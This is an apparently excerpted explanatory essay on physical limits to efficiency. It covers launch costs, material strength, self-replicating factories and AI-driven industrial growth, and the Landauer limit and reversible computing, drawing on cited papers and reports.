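People also tend to use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Sandberg says that many people started leaving the lights on after they switched to LEDs. This is a loss for anyone who wants to cut energy use, but extra light that people value is part of the gain when the question is how much a civilisation could do with the energy it has.

### One kilogram in orbit

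The difference between the efficiency of a device and the efficiency of its task is largest in spaceflight. An object in orbit 600 km up moves at about 7.6 km per second, which gives each kilogram 28.6 MJ of kinetic energy. Lifting the kilogram to that height takes another 5.4 MJ. The total is 34 MJ, or 9.4 kWh, roughly one dollar's worth of electricity.

SpaceX has advertised its Falcon 9 rocket at about $70 million a launch. When its first stage flies back to land, the rocket can carry about 17 tonnes to low orbit, at a price of about $4,000 per kilogram. This is more than 3,000 times the cost of the energy.

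Very little of this gap comes from poor engines. A rocket pushes itself forward by throwing gas backwards, and the energy released by the fuel limits how fast the gas can leave. Hydrogen and oxygen, the most energetic propellants in regular use, release about 13.4 MJ per kilogram of mixture. If all of that energy became motion, the exhaust would leave at 5.2 km per second. The best hydrogen engines reach about 4.6 km per second.

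The larger problem is that a rocket has to lift its own fuel. The ratio of its mass at the start to its mass at the end is

m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v)

where v is the exhaust speed and Δv is the change of speed the rocket needs, about 9.4 km per second to reach orbit against gravity and air resistance. With today's best engines the ratio is 7.7, and with perfect ones it would be 6.1. Perfecting the engine would thus make the rocket about a fifth lighter at launch. Someone who looked only at engines would conclude that launching had almost no room left to improve.

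A Falcon 9 burns about 155 tonnes of kerosene with liquid oxygen, which releases about 390 MJ for each kilogram of cargo, 11 or 12 times the energy the cargo ends up with. The propellants cost perhaps $15 per kilogram of cargo. A launcher that stayed on the ground and ran on electricity could in principle avoid most of this expense, but nobody has built one that can put cargo into orbit. The launch price is more than 250 times the propellant cost. The rest of it covers the second stage, which SpaceX throws away on every flight, as well as inspections, repairs, the launch site, salaries and profit.

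The reply to Murphy and Vinding shows that efficient devices do not imply efficient tasks. Heating a room, taking a shower and reaching orbit all have much more room for improvement than the machines involved. But the reply does not show that anyone can make these improvements cheaply. The dollar of electricity is a lower bound on the cost of energy alone, and no law of physics gives the minimum cost of building and inspecting a rocket. Airlines are a better guide to what might be achievable, since they reuse the whole vehicle and spend very roughly a quarter of their money on fuel. At that ratio, putting a kilogram in orbit would cost about $60, nearly 70 times less than today, with engines no better than the present ones. Cost also limits improvements to housing, on a smaller scale. Builders have known for decades how to make a house that needs hardly any heating, but most people live in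 older ones that would be expensive to rebuild.

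## Manufacturing: strong materials and factories that copy themselves

Rockets and well-insulated houses cost far more than the energy that goes into them, largely because of the work needed to make them. Manufacturing means arranging matter in a chosen way, and two measurements show roughly how well people do it. The first is how strong a material is compared with the limit set by its chemical bonds. The second is how long a production system takes to copy itself, since anything a fast-copying system can make soon becomes cheap.

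### How strong a perfect crystal would be

Pulling on a solid moves its layers of atoms apart. At first the resistance grows in proportion to the stretch, and the ratio between them is the stiffness, E. As the layers separate further, the pull between them reaches a maximum and then fades, because chemical bonds have a short range. A simple approximation for the stress σ, which is the force per unit of area, is

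σ = σmax sin(πx/r)

where x is the extra distance between two layers and r is the extra distance at which the pull has disappeared. For small x the formula has to match the measured stiffness, which gives a stress of Ex/a if a is the normal distance between layers. It follows that

σmax = Er/(πa)

If the pull disappears once the layers are a third further apart than normal, the maximum pull is a little over a tenth of the stiffness. The stiffness of steel is about 200 gigapascals (GPa), and one GPa is roughly ten thousand times atmospheric pressure. A perfect crystal of iron should therefore withstand something like 20 GPa, while ordinary structural steel breaks at about 0.45 GPa.

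The difference comes from defects. In a perfect crystal, one layer of atoms could slide over another only if all the bonds between them gave way at once. Real metals contain dislocations, which are lines where a layer of atoms ends inside the crystal. A dislocation lets the layers slip one row at a time, much as a person can shift a heavy carpet by pushing a ruck across it. Geoffrey Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi independently proposed this explanation in 1934. Brittle materials usually fail because of cracks. The English engineer A. A. Griffith showed in 1921 that a crack of depth c grows once the stress reaches about

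√(2Eγ/πc)

where γ is the energy needed to create a square metre of new surface. In glass, a scratch a thousandth of a millimetre deep brings the strength down from about 7 GPa to about 0.2.

Removing every defect would not always improve a material. Steel bends before it breaks because dislocations can move, and the bending blunts the tips of cracks. A flawless crystal breaks without bending first. Metallurgists therefore strengthen steel by adding obstacles that impede the dislocations. In 2014, researchers in Germany used this method to reach a strength of 7 GPa in very thin wire.

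Samples with hardly any defects come much closer to the theoretical strength, but they are tiny. In 1956 S. S. Brenner of General Electric stretched iron whiskers, hair-like single crystals, and the strongest held 13 GPa. In 2008 Changgu Lee and colleagues at Columbia University pressed a diamond tip into graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, laid over holes about a micrometre wide. It broke at 130 GPa, but the stress was that high only under the tip, in a patch some tens of nanometres across. Carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of graphene rolled into cylinders, have come near this strength at visible lengths. A group at Tsinghua University reported in 2018 that bundles of a few nanotubes, several centimetres long, held more than 80 GPa.

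| Material | Size of the sample | Strength (GPa) | Share of its stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural steel | any | 0.45 | 1/440 |
| Strongest steel wire | thinner than a hair | 7 | 1/30 |
| Best commercial carbon fibre | kilometres long | 8 | 1/40 |
| Iron whisker | 1.6 micrometres thick | 13 | 1/15 to 1/20 |
| Nanotube bundle | centimetres long, a few tubes thick | 80 | 1/12 |
| Graphene | tens of nanometres across | 130 | 1/8 |

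Structural steel is about two and a half orders of magnitude weaker than graphene, and the best carbon fibre is a little over one order of magnitude weaker. Carbon forms some of the strongest bonds in chemistry, so nothing made of ordinary atoms is likely to be much stronger than graphene. The first obstacle to reaching that strength is size, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad flaw, and a single one can be enough to break it. Spinning many short nanotubes into a thread doesn't solve the problem, because the tubes slide past each other long before they break. A cable as strong as graphene would need almost every atom in the right place over metres or kilometres.

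### Twenty minutes or fifteen years

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a machine that placed one per second would need more than 100,000 times the age of the universe to place them all. Finishing in a reasonable time would take an enormous number of machines, and the easiest way to get them would be to start with a few that can build copies of themselves.

Living things can copy themselves quickly. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, the fastest microalgae double in about two hours, and the fastest duckweed, a tiny floating plant, takes a little over a day. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives doubling times of a quarter of a million years for foraging economies, a thousand years for farming and fifteen years for industry, which is nearly 400,000 times as long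 as *E. coli* takes.

That figure is somewhat unfair to industry, because a bacterium in rich broth receives its amino acids ready-made, while an economy has to start from ore. But microalgae start from light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and they are still more than 60,000 times faster. A better explanation for industry's slowness is that the economy isn't set up to copy itself. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

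### The heat a self-copying system must give off

Physics sets a minimum on the heat that copying produces. The American physicist Jeremy England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived one from the fact that the laws governing atoms work equally well in reverse. A process that runs forwards far more readily than backwards has to create entropy:

ΔS ≥ k ln(p₁/p₂)

Here ΔS is the total entropy created in the system and its surroundings, p₁ is the probability of the forward process, and p₂ is the probability of its reversal. When a bacterium divides, the forward process turns one cell and some food into two cells. The reversal would turn one cell back into food. The less likely the reversal is, the more entropy the division must create, mostly by giving off heat.

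Nobody can observe a cell turning back into food, so England estimated how unlikely this is from the breaking of peptide bonds, the links in protein chains. According to the preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each would take some 600 years to break on its own. England argued that a full reversal must be less likely than all of them breaking in the time a cell takes to divide. He put the probability of that at e to the power of minus 67 billion, so the entropy created must be at least 67 billion k. Real cells create about 330 billion k, or five times the minimum. This ratio depends heavily on the details of the estimate. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* puts it at about six, and the preprint puts it at less than three.

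A cell that is close to the minimum for heat can still be far from any limit on speed. The division time enters England's formula only through a logarithm. In the preprint's version, halving the time adds about 1.4 k per peptide bond to the minimum, while the cell already creates around 220 k per bond. Bacteria could therefore grow much faster without breaking the second law, as MIT News notes, but their own machinery limits them first. Ribosomes, which make proteins, contain about 7,500 amino acids each and add roughly 20 a second to a growing chain, so a ribosome needs about six minutes just to make the protein for another ribosome.

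The bound is in dispute. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the relation by a different method and found that it rests on "serious physical ideas". Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general relation but rejects the usual reading, which connects heat to the rates at which organisms multiply and die. Bacteria do not turn back into food when they die. Their real death rate is about one in 2,000 per generation, and putting that into the formula gives a minimum of only 7.6 k, less than the entropy created when a cell uses up one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. Kolchinsky also questions England's use of the breakdown of a self-copying RNA molecule as a stand-in for the true reversal of copying. The breakdown takes about four years, whereas experiments have found that the true reversal can run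 at a minute per link. The claim that *E. coli* is nearly as efficient as possible is therefore shaky. The conclusion about speed still holds, because a weaker bound restricts speed even less.

### Drexler's factories and Smalley's objections

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would copy themselves like bacteria but build with strong materials. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes molecular arms, about 100 nanometres long, that would hold a reactive fragment of a molecule and press it against one chosen spot on a workpiece, so that it could bond nowhere else. Heat makes such an arm tremble, typically by a distance of

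√(kT/s)

where s is the arm's stiffness. For 10 newtons per metre at room temperature this is 0.02 nanometres, and the bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so a stiff enough arm should hit the right atom. Most of the parts, including gears, bearings and molecular computing elements, would consist of diamond-like carbon. Drexler calculated that a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram could turn out its own weight in products in roughly an hour. The book is exploratory engineering in Sandberg's sense, like the British Interplanetary Society's Moon rocket.

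Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. He said that a chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms at once, and that controlling them all would take more manipulating "fingers" than there is room for. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. He said that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without fingers, and that his machines' arms would bring whole molecular fragments together, which would then react through ordinary chemistry.

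In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes need water and that a factory working in water could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. Without water, he wrote, pushing two molecules together would not make them react in the desired way. Drexler answered that chemists carry out many reactions without water or enzymes, and that accurate positioning would prevent unwanted reactions.

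Drexler had the stronger argument about the fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that is not in the book. Smalley was also partly wrong about water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. But his remaining doubt was reasonable. Every step of building a machine, including the arms themselves, needs a workable reaction, and calculations alone could not show that a complete set exists. A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar view in its 2006 review of the American nanotechnology programme. It accepted that theorists could calculate the performance of such factories, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that the factories would eventually attain. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

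Experiments have confirmed individual steps of molecular manufacturing. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used a fine tip to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another back by mechanical contact alone. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule that joins amino acids in a fixed order, as a ribosome does, but takes about twelve hours to add each one. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing places phosphorus atoms in silicon with near-atomic precision, and in 2025 it described a processor with 11 quantum bits made this way. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported a technique in which molecules standing on a surface pull hydrogen atoms off a probe, one at a time. Other laboratories make billions of boxes, hinges and moving arms out of folded DNA, but these are soft and many contain errors. No one has publicly shown a molecular factory, let alone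 one that builds another.

### How fast robot factories could double

Factories with machines of ordinary size could also copy themselves if robots replaced the workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, predicts that this process will begin once AI can do human work. At first, AI would direct human labourers. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving office workers into manual jobs. Robots would then take over the manual work, and their number could grow exponentially.

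The note estimates the first doubling time in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because AI could run the factories better and around the clock. The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice the average pace, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Paying up front for new factories, a cost that owners normally spread over ten years or so, lengthens the doubling time to one or two years. Saving the wages of engineers and managers shortens it again to about one year. Forethought is less confident than these calculations suggest, and elsewhere the note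 gives the doubling time as "a few years".

Both estimates treat a dollar of output as if it could become any machine, although a shoe factory can't produce lathes. Binder avoids this with American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In such a model, an economy that grows at the rate g and puts everything back into production must satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

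where x lists the output of every industry, A the materials each uses up, D the equipment that wears out and K the equipment each needs. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible g. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the series behind Binder's article, puts it at about 0.8 a year, which means a doubling in ten or eleven months with present methods and robot labour. Delays in construction lengthen this, though to well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. With methods chosen for speed, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* arrives at four to eight months.

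Using less energy per tonne of material would contribute little to this speed. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* notes that the best iron and aluminium plants use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum. The speed comes from running machines all the time and turning most of their output into more machines.

Robot production today is nowhere near such rates. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and that the number was doubling every six months from this tiny base. The output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's supply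 of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume human workers and managers and leave out robots that build robots, so their figures apply to the start of an industrial explosion and are little guide to its later speed.

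Computer chips may be a worse bottleneck than gears. Several readers of Binder's series raised this, and he answers that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to expand chip-making early. That addresses the cost but not the long lead times of a very intricate supply chain, and he concedes he hasn't examined it in detail. He has a better answer to the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

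Other critics doubt that anyone would want such growth. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder expects competition between companies and between states to keep reinvestment high, but a table of industrial purchases cannot support that political prediction. The introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum says more generally that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

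### What living things prove

Forethought thinks that robots could eventually double in number in days or weeks. Its main evidence is that populations of fruit flies and rats double that quickly, even though these animals have brains and can carry out fairly complicated behaviour. Forethought also extrapolates from cost trends. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and the Earth receives enough sunlight for a billion times as many humanoid robots as people had built by 2025. Extending the trend to that limit brings the doubling time down to a few hours under the middle assumption about costs, and to less than a second under the most favourable one. No factory could even move parts across its floor in less than a second, so the trend must fail at some point, and the animals are better evidence.

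Organisms show that machines made of molecules can copy themselves from cheap materials with moderate energy, but no organism is fast, strong and general at once. *E. coli* copies itself quickly, but it is soft and makes only what its enzymes can produce in water. An oak makes tonnes of strong wood but takes decades. Limpet teeth contain the strongest biological material yet measured, which withstands up to 6.5 GPa in microscopic samples, about as much as the best steel wire, but limpets make only tiny amounts of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large structure in shape or move energy over long distances. Industry can do all three, but takes fifteen years to copy itself.

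This trade-off comes partly from geometry. A molecule drifting at random takes about L²/D to cover a distance L, where D measures how easily it moves. A small molecule in water crosses a bacterium in about a thousandth of a second but takes about a day to cross a centimetre. Anything large therefore needs pipes, pumps or conveyors, and has to build those too. In principle, a system could avoid the delay by multiplying while small and assembling something large afterwards. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* describes hypothetical swarms of fly-like creatures that breed within days and then merge into large working robots. Drexler's factory would also join small blocks into larger ones. Neither approach has been tried at a useful scale.

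A contributor to the online discussion *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* argues that cells are already "pareto-optimal practical nanobots", meaning that no design could improve on them in one respect without being worse in another. Even if that were true of bacteria, natural selection favored them for reproducing in places like guts and puddles, where the ability to build something like a bridge would not have helped. The lack of a fast, strong and general organism is therefore only weak evidence that such a machine is physically impossible.

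## The energy a computation needs

England estimates that a dividing bacterium gives off about five times the minimum heat, though his estimate is disputed. The best computer chips give off millions of times the minimum for the arithmetic they do. The formula for the chips' minimum is better established than England's estimate. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961 from the fact that ordinary computers discard information.

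### How an AND gate loses information

Computers process bits with gates, small circuits that turn one or more input bits into an output. An AND gate has two inputs, and its output is 1 only if both of them are 1. If the output is 1, the inputs must therefore have been 1 and 1. If the output is 0, they could have been 00, 01 or 10, and nobody can tell which from the output alone. When all four combinations are equally likely, this happens three-quarters of the time, and it would take log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, to settle which of the three it was. A gate that keeps only its output therefore loses on average

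¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits

Once the gate has discarded its inputs, the circuit has fewer states it could be in, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2 for every bit lost. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat Q given off at temperature T raises it by Q/T, so for each bit

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at 300 K takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At the same temperature, an AND gate with random inputs must give off at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation.

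The limit applies only to the loss of information. There is no minimum energy for storing a bit, moving it or flipping it from 0 to 1. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, add that the limit holds for machines that reuse their memory. A computer with an endless supply of blank memory could keep all its old bits and never use energy to erase them, but making the memory blank would have taken energy.

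### Experiments on single bits

The philosopher of science John Norton objected to Landauer's argument in 2005. He argued that a memory bit with an unknown value is still in one definite state, so physicists should not treat it like a gas that spreads over two states.

Experiments have since supported Landauer's figure. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon made a one-bit memory from a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide, floating in water. A laser created two resting places for the bead, one for 0 and one for 1, with an energy barrier between them. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier, pushed the bead gently to one side and raised the barrier again, so that the bead ended in the same place wherever it had started. They used the bead's recorded motion to calculate how much heat it gave to the water. Quick erasures gave off more than kT ln 2, and the average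 fell towards that limit as the cycles grew longer, up to tens of seconds. Some single erasures gave off less than the limit because chance collisions with water molecules helped move the bead, but the average did not fall below it.

A group at Simon Fraser University repeated the test in 2014 with a more precise trap and came within a few per cent of kT ln 2. In 2016, researchers at Berkeley obtained results consistent with the limit when they erased bits stored in tiny magnets, which are much more like real computer memory than a bead in water is.

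Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) tested a faster kind of bit in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*. They used a niobium film cooled to 4.2 K, in which a tiny whirlpool of electric current can rest in either of two neighbouring spots. They rocked the whirlpool back and forth up to about 100,000 times a second and calculated the energy lost from the delay in its magnetic signal. In the best case, a full cycle dissipated four times the Landauer limit at that temperature. Steady rocking does not force a bit into a known state, so they had to simulate erasure, and the simulated energy loss was within an order of magnitude of the limit. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* puts their estimate at about five times the limit. It also reports that one of the three reviewers opposed publication because the team had inferred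 rather than measured the work done on the whirlpool.

At 4.2 K the Landauer limit is 71 times lower than at room temperature, but cooling a computer doesn't get round it. To move heat Q from a cold chip at temperature Tc into a room at Th, even a perfect refrigerator needs work equal to Q(Th/Tc − 1). Together with the Q that the chip used in the first place, this comes to

kTc ln 2 × Th/Tc = kTh ln 2

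which is exactly the limit at room temperature. Real refrigerators do worse. The large helium plants that cool particle accelerators use around 250 joules to remove one joule at this temperature, so a bit that ran at five times the cold limit would cost about 18 times the warm one.

### Six and a half orders of magnitude

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and a chip's efficiency is usually measured in FLOP per joule. To compare chips with the Landauer limit, we need to know how many bits a FLOP erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, estimates that an 8-bit operation erases about eight bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. The note rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the ceiling is then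 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts present chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is lower than the ceiling by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Manufacturers' figures lead to much the same result. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that came out in 2024, performs up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second at 1,000 watts. That is 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, nearly 6.9 orders of magnitude below a ceiling of 3.5 × 10¹⁹. Nvidia gives a figure of about 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second for the B200's successor, Rubin, which it presented in January 2026, and press reports put the power at 1,800 to 2,300 watts. That is 8 to 10 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, about 6.6 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. All of these are peak rates, which real programs seldom reach.

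Both sides of such a comparison have to use the same number format, because arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives 16-bit efficiencies of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for Nvidia's older H100 and 2.1 × 10¹² for a chip made by Meta. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips would need about 44 years to gain 6.5 orders of magnitude.

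### Why ordinary chips cannot get near the limit

The ten erasures are the weakest step in Forethought's estimate. Comparing inputs with outputs gives the minimum information a multiplication has to lose, but an ordinary circuit loses more because each gate inside it discards its own inputs. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits. With random inputs, these would lose roughly 30 bits in total, compared with about five under Forethought's rule. To reach five, a designer would have to make nearly all of the steps inside the multiplier reversible. Forethought's ceiling, which it presents as a limit for non-reversible computing, therefore already assumes a good deal of reversible computing.

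A participant in the online discussion *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* goes to the other extreme and allows a million erasures per FLOP for a games console, which leaves room for perhaps three orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency. Another participant replies that a million seems excessive, and it almost certainly is. Even an H100 has only about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, by Ho and colleagues' count, and typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at a time.

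Reliability adds a larger cost. Heat makes everything in a chip jitter, and the probability that the jitter carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly

e^(−E/kT)

With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance of an error is one half, so the bit would be useless as memory. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, they make about 5 × 10²⁶ switches in a year. To have only one error in that time, the barrier must be about 61 kT, or nearly 90 times kT ln 2. A slow device can recover most of this energy, as the bead in Lyon did when the researchers lowered its barrier gently. An ordinary chip drains the charge from a transistor all at once and loses all the energy stored there. If a 4-bit FLOP takes 30 switches, the fewest Ho and colleagues consider possible, such a chip can do at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per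 joule.

That figure leaves out the energy needed to move data. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length. Ho and colleagues list typical energies in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules): about 150 for one 16-bit operation, 600 for sending a bit across the chip, and 5,000 for fetching a bit from the main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations, so programmers try to use each number many times once it is on the chip. Even so, Caballo Compute's *The Physics of Intelligence* estimates that a B200 uses 50 to 70 per cent of its energy outside the cores that do the arithmetic. Sending a bit across a chip takes about 200 million times kT ln 2, although no law of physics sets a minimum energy for moving it.

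### Epoch's 200-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues, who worked on this at Epoch AI, combined the two costs to find out how much better present chip technology could become. They considered only CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all processors. In slightly simplified form, their model of the energy per FLOP is

E = N(q + CV²)

Here N is the number of transistors that switch for each FLOP, q the energy lost in each switch, C the capacitance of the wire that the switch charges, and V the voltage. The model leaves out the current that leaks through idle transistors, because the researchers found that it would add little in a well-optimised chip.

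None of these quantities has a known minimum, so they chose a range for each. N runs from 30, for a bare multiplier, to 3,000, for one with all its control circuits. The energy per switch runs from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or from about 10 to 350 times kT ln 2. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.6 and 0.1. For the wires, they assumed at best a tenfold drop in capacitance per metre, which has stayed the same since at least 2007, and lengths that shrink along with the transistors. Near the middle of all these ranges, a FLOP takes 300 switches at 60 times kT ln 2 each, and the wires use about as much energy again.

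They then drew random values from the ranges many times. The results centred on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers that are four times as long takes about 16 times the work, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers, roughly 200 times what an H100 achieves. In a summary for Epoch's website, Ho and colleagues put the possible gain at 50 to 1,000 times. At Rahman's rate of 40 per cent a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that processors have become about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times more efficient since ENIAC, a computer from 1946.

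Put in the same number format, the estimates show where most of Forethought's room for improvement goes.

| What the estimate allows for | Ceiling, in 4-bit FLOP per joule | Room above a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit with five erasures per FLOP | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 8 million |
| Thirty reliable switches, no wires | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 15,000 |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for silicon, with wires | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 500 |

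A B200 can perform 9 × 10¹² 4-bit FLOP per joule. Its room in the last row is 500 rather than 200 because halving the length of the numbers only doubles a real chip's speed, while in the model it cuts energy use by three-quarters.

The factor of 200 is therefore uncertain in both directions. It depends on the format, and the optimistic end of the range would require transistors far smaller than the industry expects to make. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, while the model's best case requires 2.5 nanometres. However, the limit applies only to a particular kind of chip design. Ho and colleagues leave out chips that send data by light, do arithmetic inside the memory or recover the energy of each switch, and any of these might exceed the limit.

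An average data centre draws about 50% more power than its computers use, mostly for cooling, and the best draw about 10% more. This overhead adds at most a fifth of an order of magnitude to the energy a computation needs, far less than the wires or the need for reliable switches adds.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit would not apply to a computer that never lost information. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if one can always recover the input from the output. An AND gate is not reversible, but in 1980 Tommaso Toffoli, then at MIT, described a reversible gate that does the same job. It takes three bits, a, b and c, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b. Each of the eight possible inputs gives a different output, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

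Landauer considered keeping the leftover bits, but concluded that they would eventually fill the memory and the computer would have to erase them, so keeping them would only postpone the energy use. In 1973, his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid erasing them. The computer works out the answer, keeping a record of every step, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns the record to its original blank state without erasing anything. Only the answer and the input remain. This takes twice as long as an ordinary computation (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

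A long computation would still need an enormous record before it could start running backwards. In 1989 Bennett reduced the size of this record by undoing the work in stages. The computer runs the first half of a job, uses the result to run the second half, and then runs the first half in reverse to clear the memory that half used. This takes three half-runs instead of two, and each half can be split in the same way. A job of 1,024 stages would then need space for about 11 intermediate results at a time instead of 1,024, but would take 3¹⁰ stage-runs, or 58 times as long. A computer with more memory can finish sooner.

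Reversible computing also trades time for energy in the circuits themselves. Suppose that a transistor and its wire have capacitance C, and that current reaches them through a resistance R. Applying the full voltage V at once turns ½CV² into heat. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t that is much longer than RC, the current is CV/t, and the heat is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

Taking ten times as long thus cuts the heat to a tenth. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. It also works for ordinary wires, so *Brain Efficiency*, a forum essay, goes too far in claiming that reversible signalling along wires requires superconductors, at least for signals that can be slow. Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak current all the time, and the leak wastes more energy the longer an operation takes.

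The charge can flow back to the power supply only if the circuit also undoes the computation that put it there. *RENESIS (2026)*, a paper on software that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, concludes that a gate that loses information wastes the whole switching energy, which is far more than kT ln 2. For chips that anyone could build soon, recovering this energy is the main reason to compute reversibly, and the Landauer limit hardly matters. Reversible circuits need extra wires, produce leftover outputs, and take time to undo each step.

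A data centre could make up for slow chips by using more of them. If each chip ran ten times more slowly and used a tenth of the energy per operation, ten chips would do the work of one for a tenth of the electricity. But Ho and colleagues found that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Nine more chips at that price would cost $270,000 and save $2,700 in electricity. Part of the price was Nvidia's profit, and using more, slower chips would make more economic sense if chips became much cheaper or electricity much more expensive. At present prices, though, a reversible data centre would become too expensive long before it reached a physical limit.

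The best-known advocate of reversible computing is Michael Frank, who worked on it at MIT in the 1990s and later at Sandia National Laboratories. His *Reversible Computing* (2021) called it the only future for general digital computing, because conventional chips were approaching hard thermodynamic limits. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) reports his estimate that it might make computers up to 4,000 times more efficient. Applied to Forethought's figure for present chips, that gain would still leave them almost a thousand times below Forethought's ceiling. Nobody has a design for a reversible computer that would beat the Landauer limit while doing useful work quickly.

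### What the prototype chips have shown

Frank now works for Vaire Computing, a London company that has made the most advanced prototype. In May 2025 the company said that its technology could halve the electricity used in many computations, though Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified this. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August the company's test chip, Ice River, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a similar figure, an improvement by a factor of 1.41, for an adding circuit, and a factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors that computes nothing.

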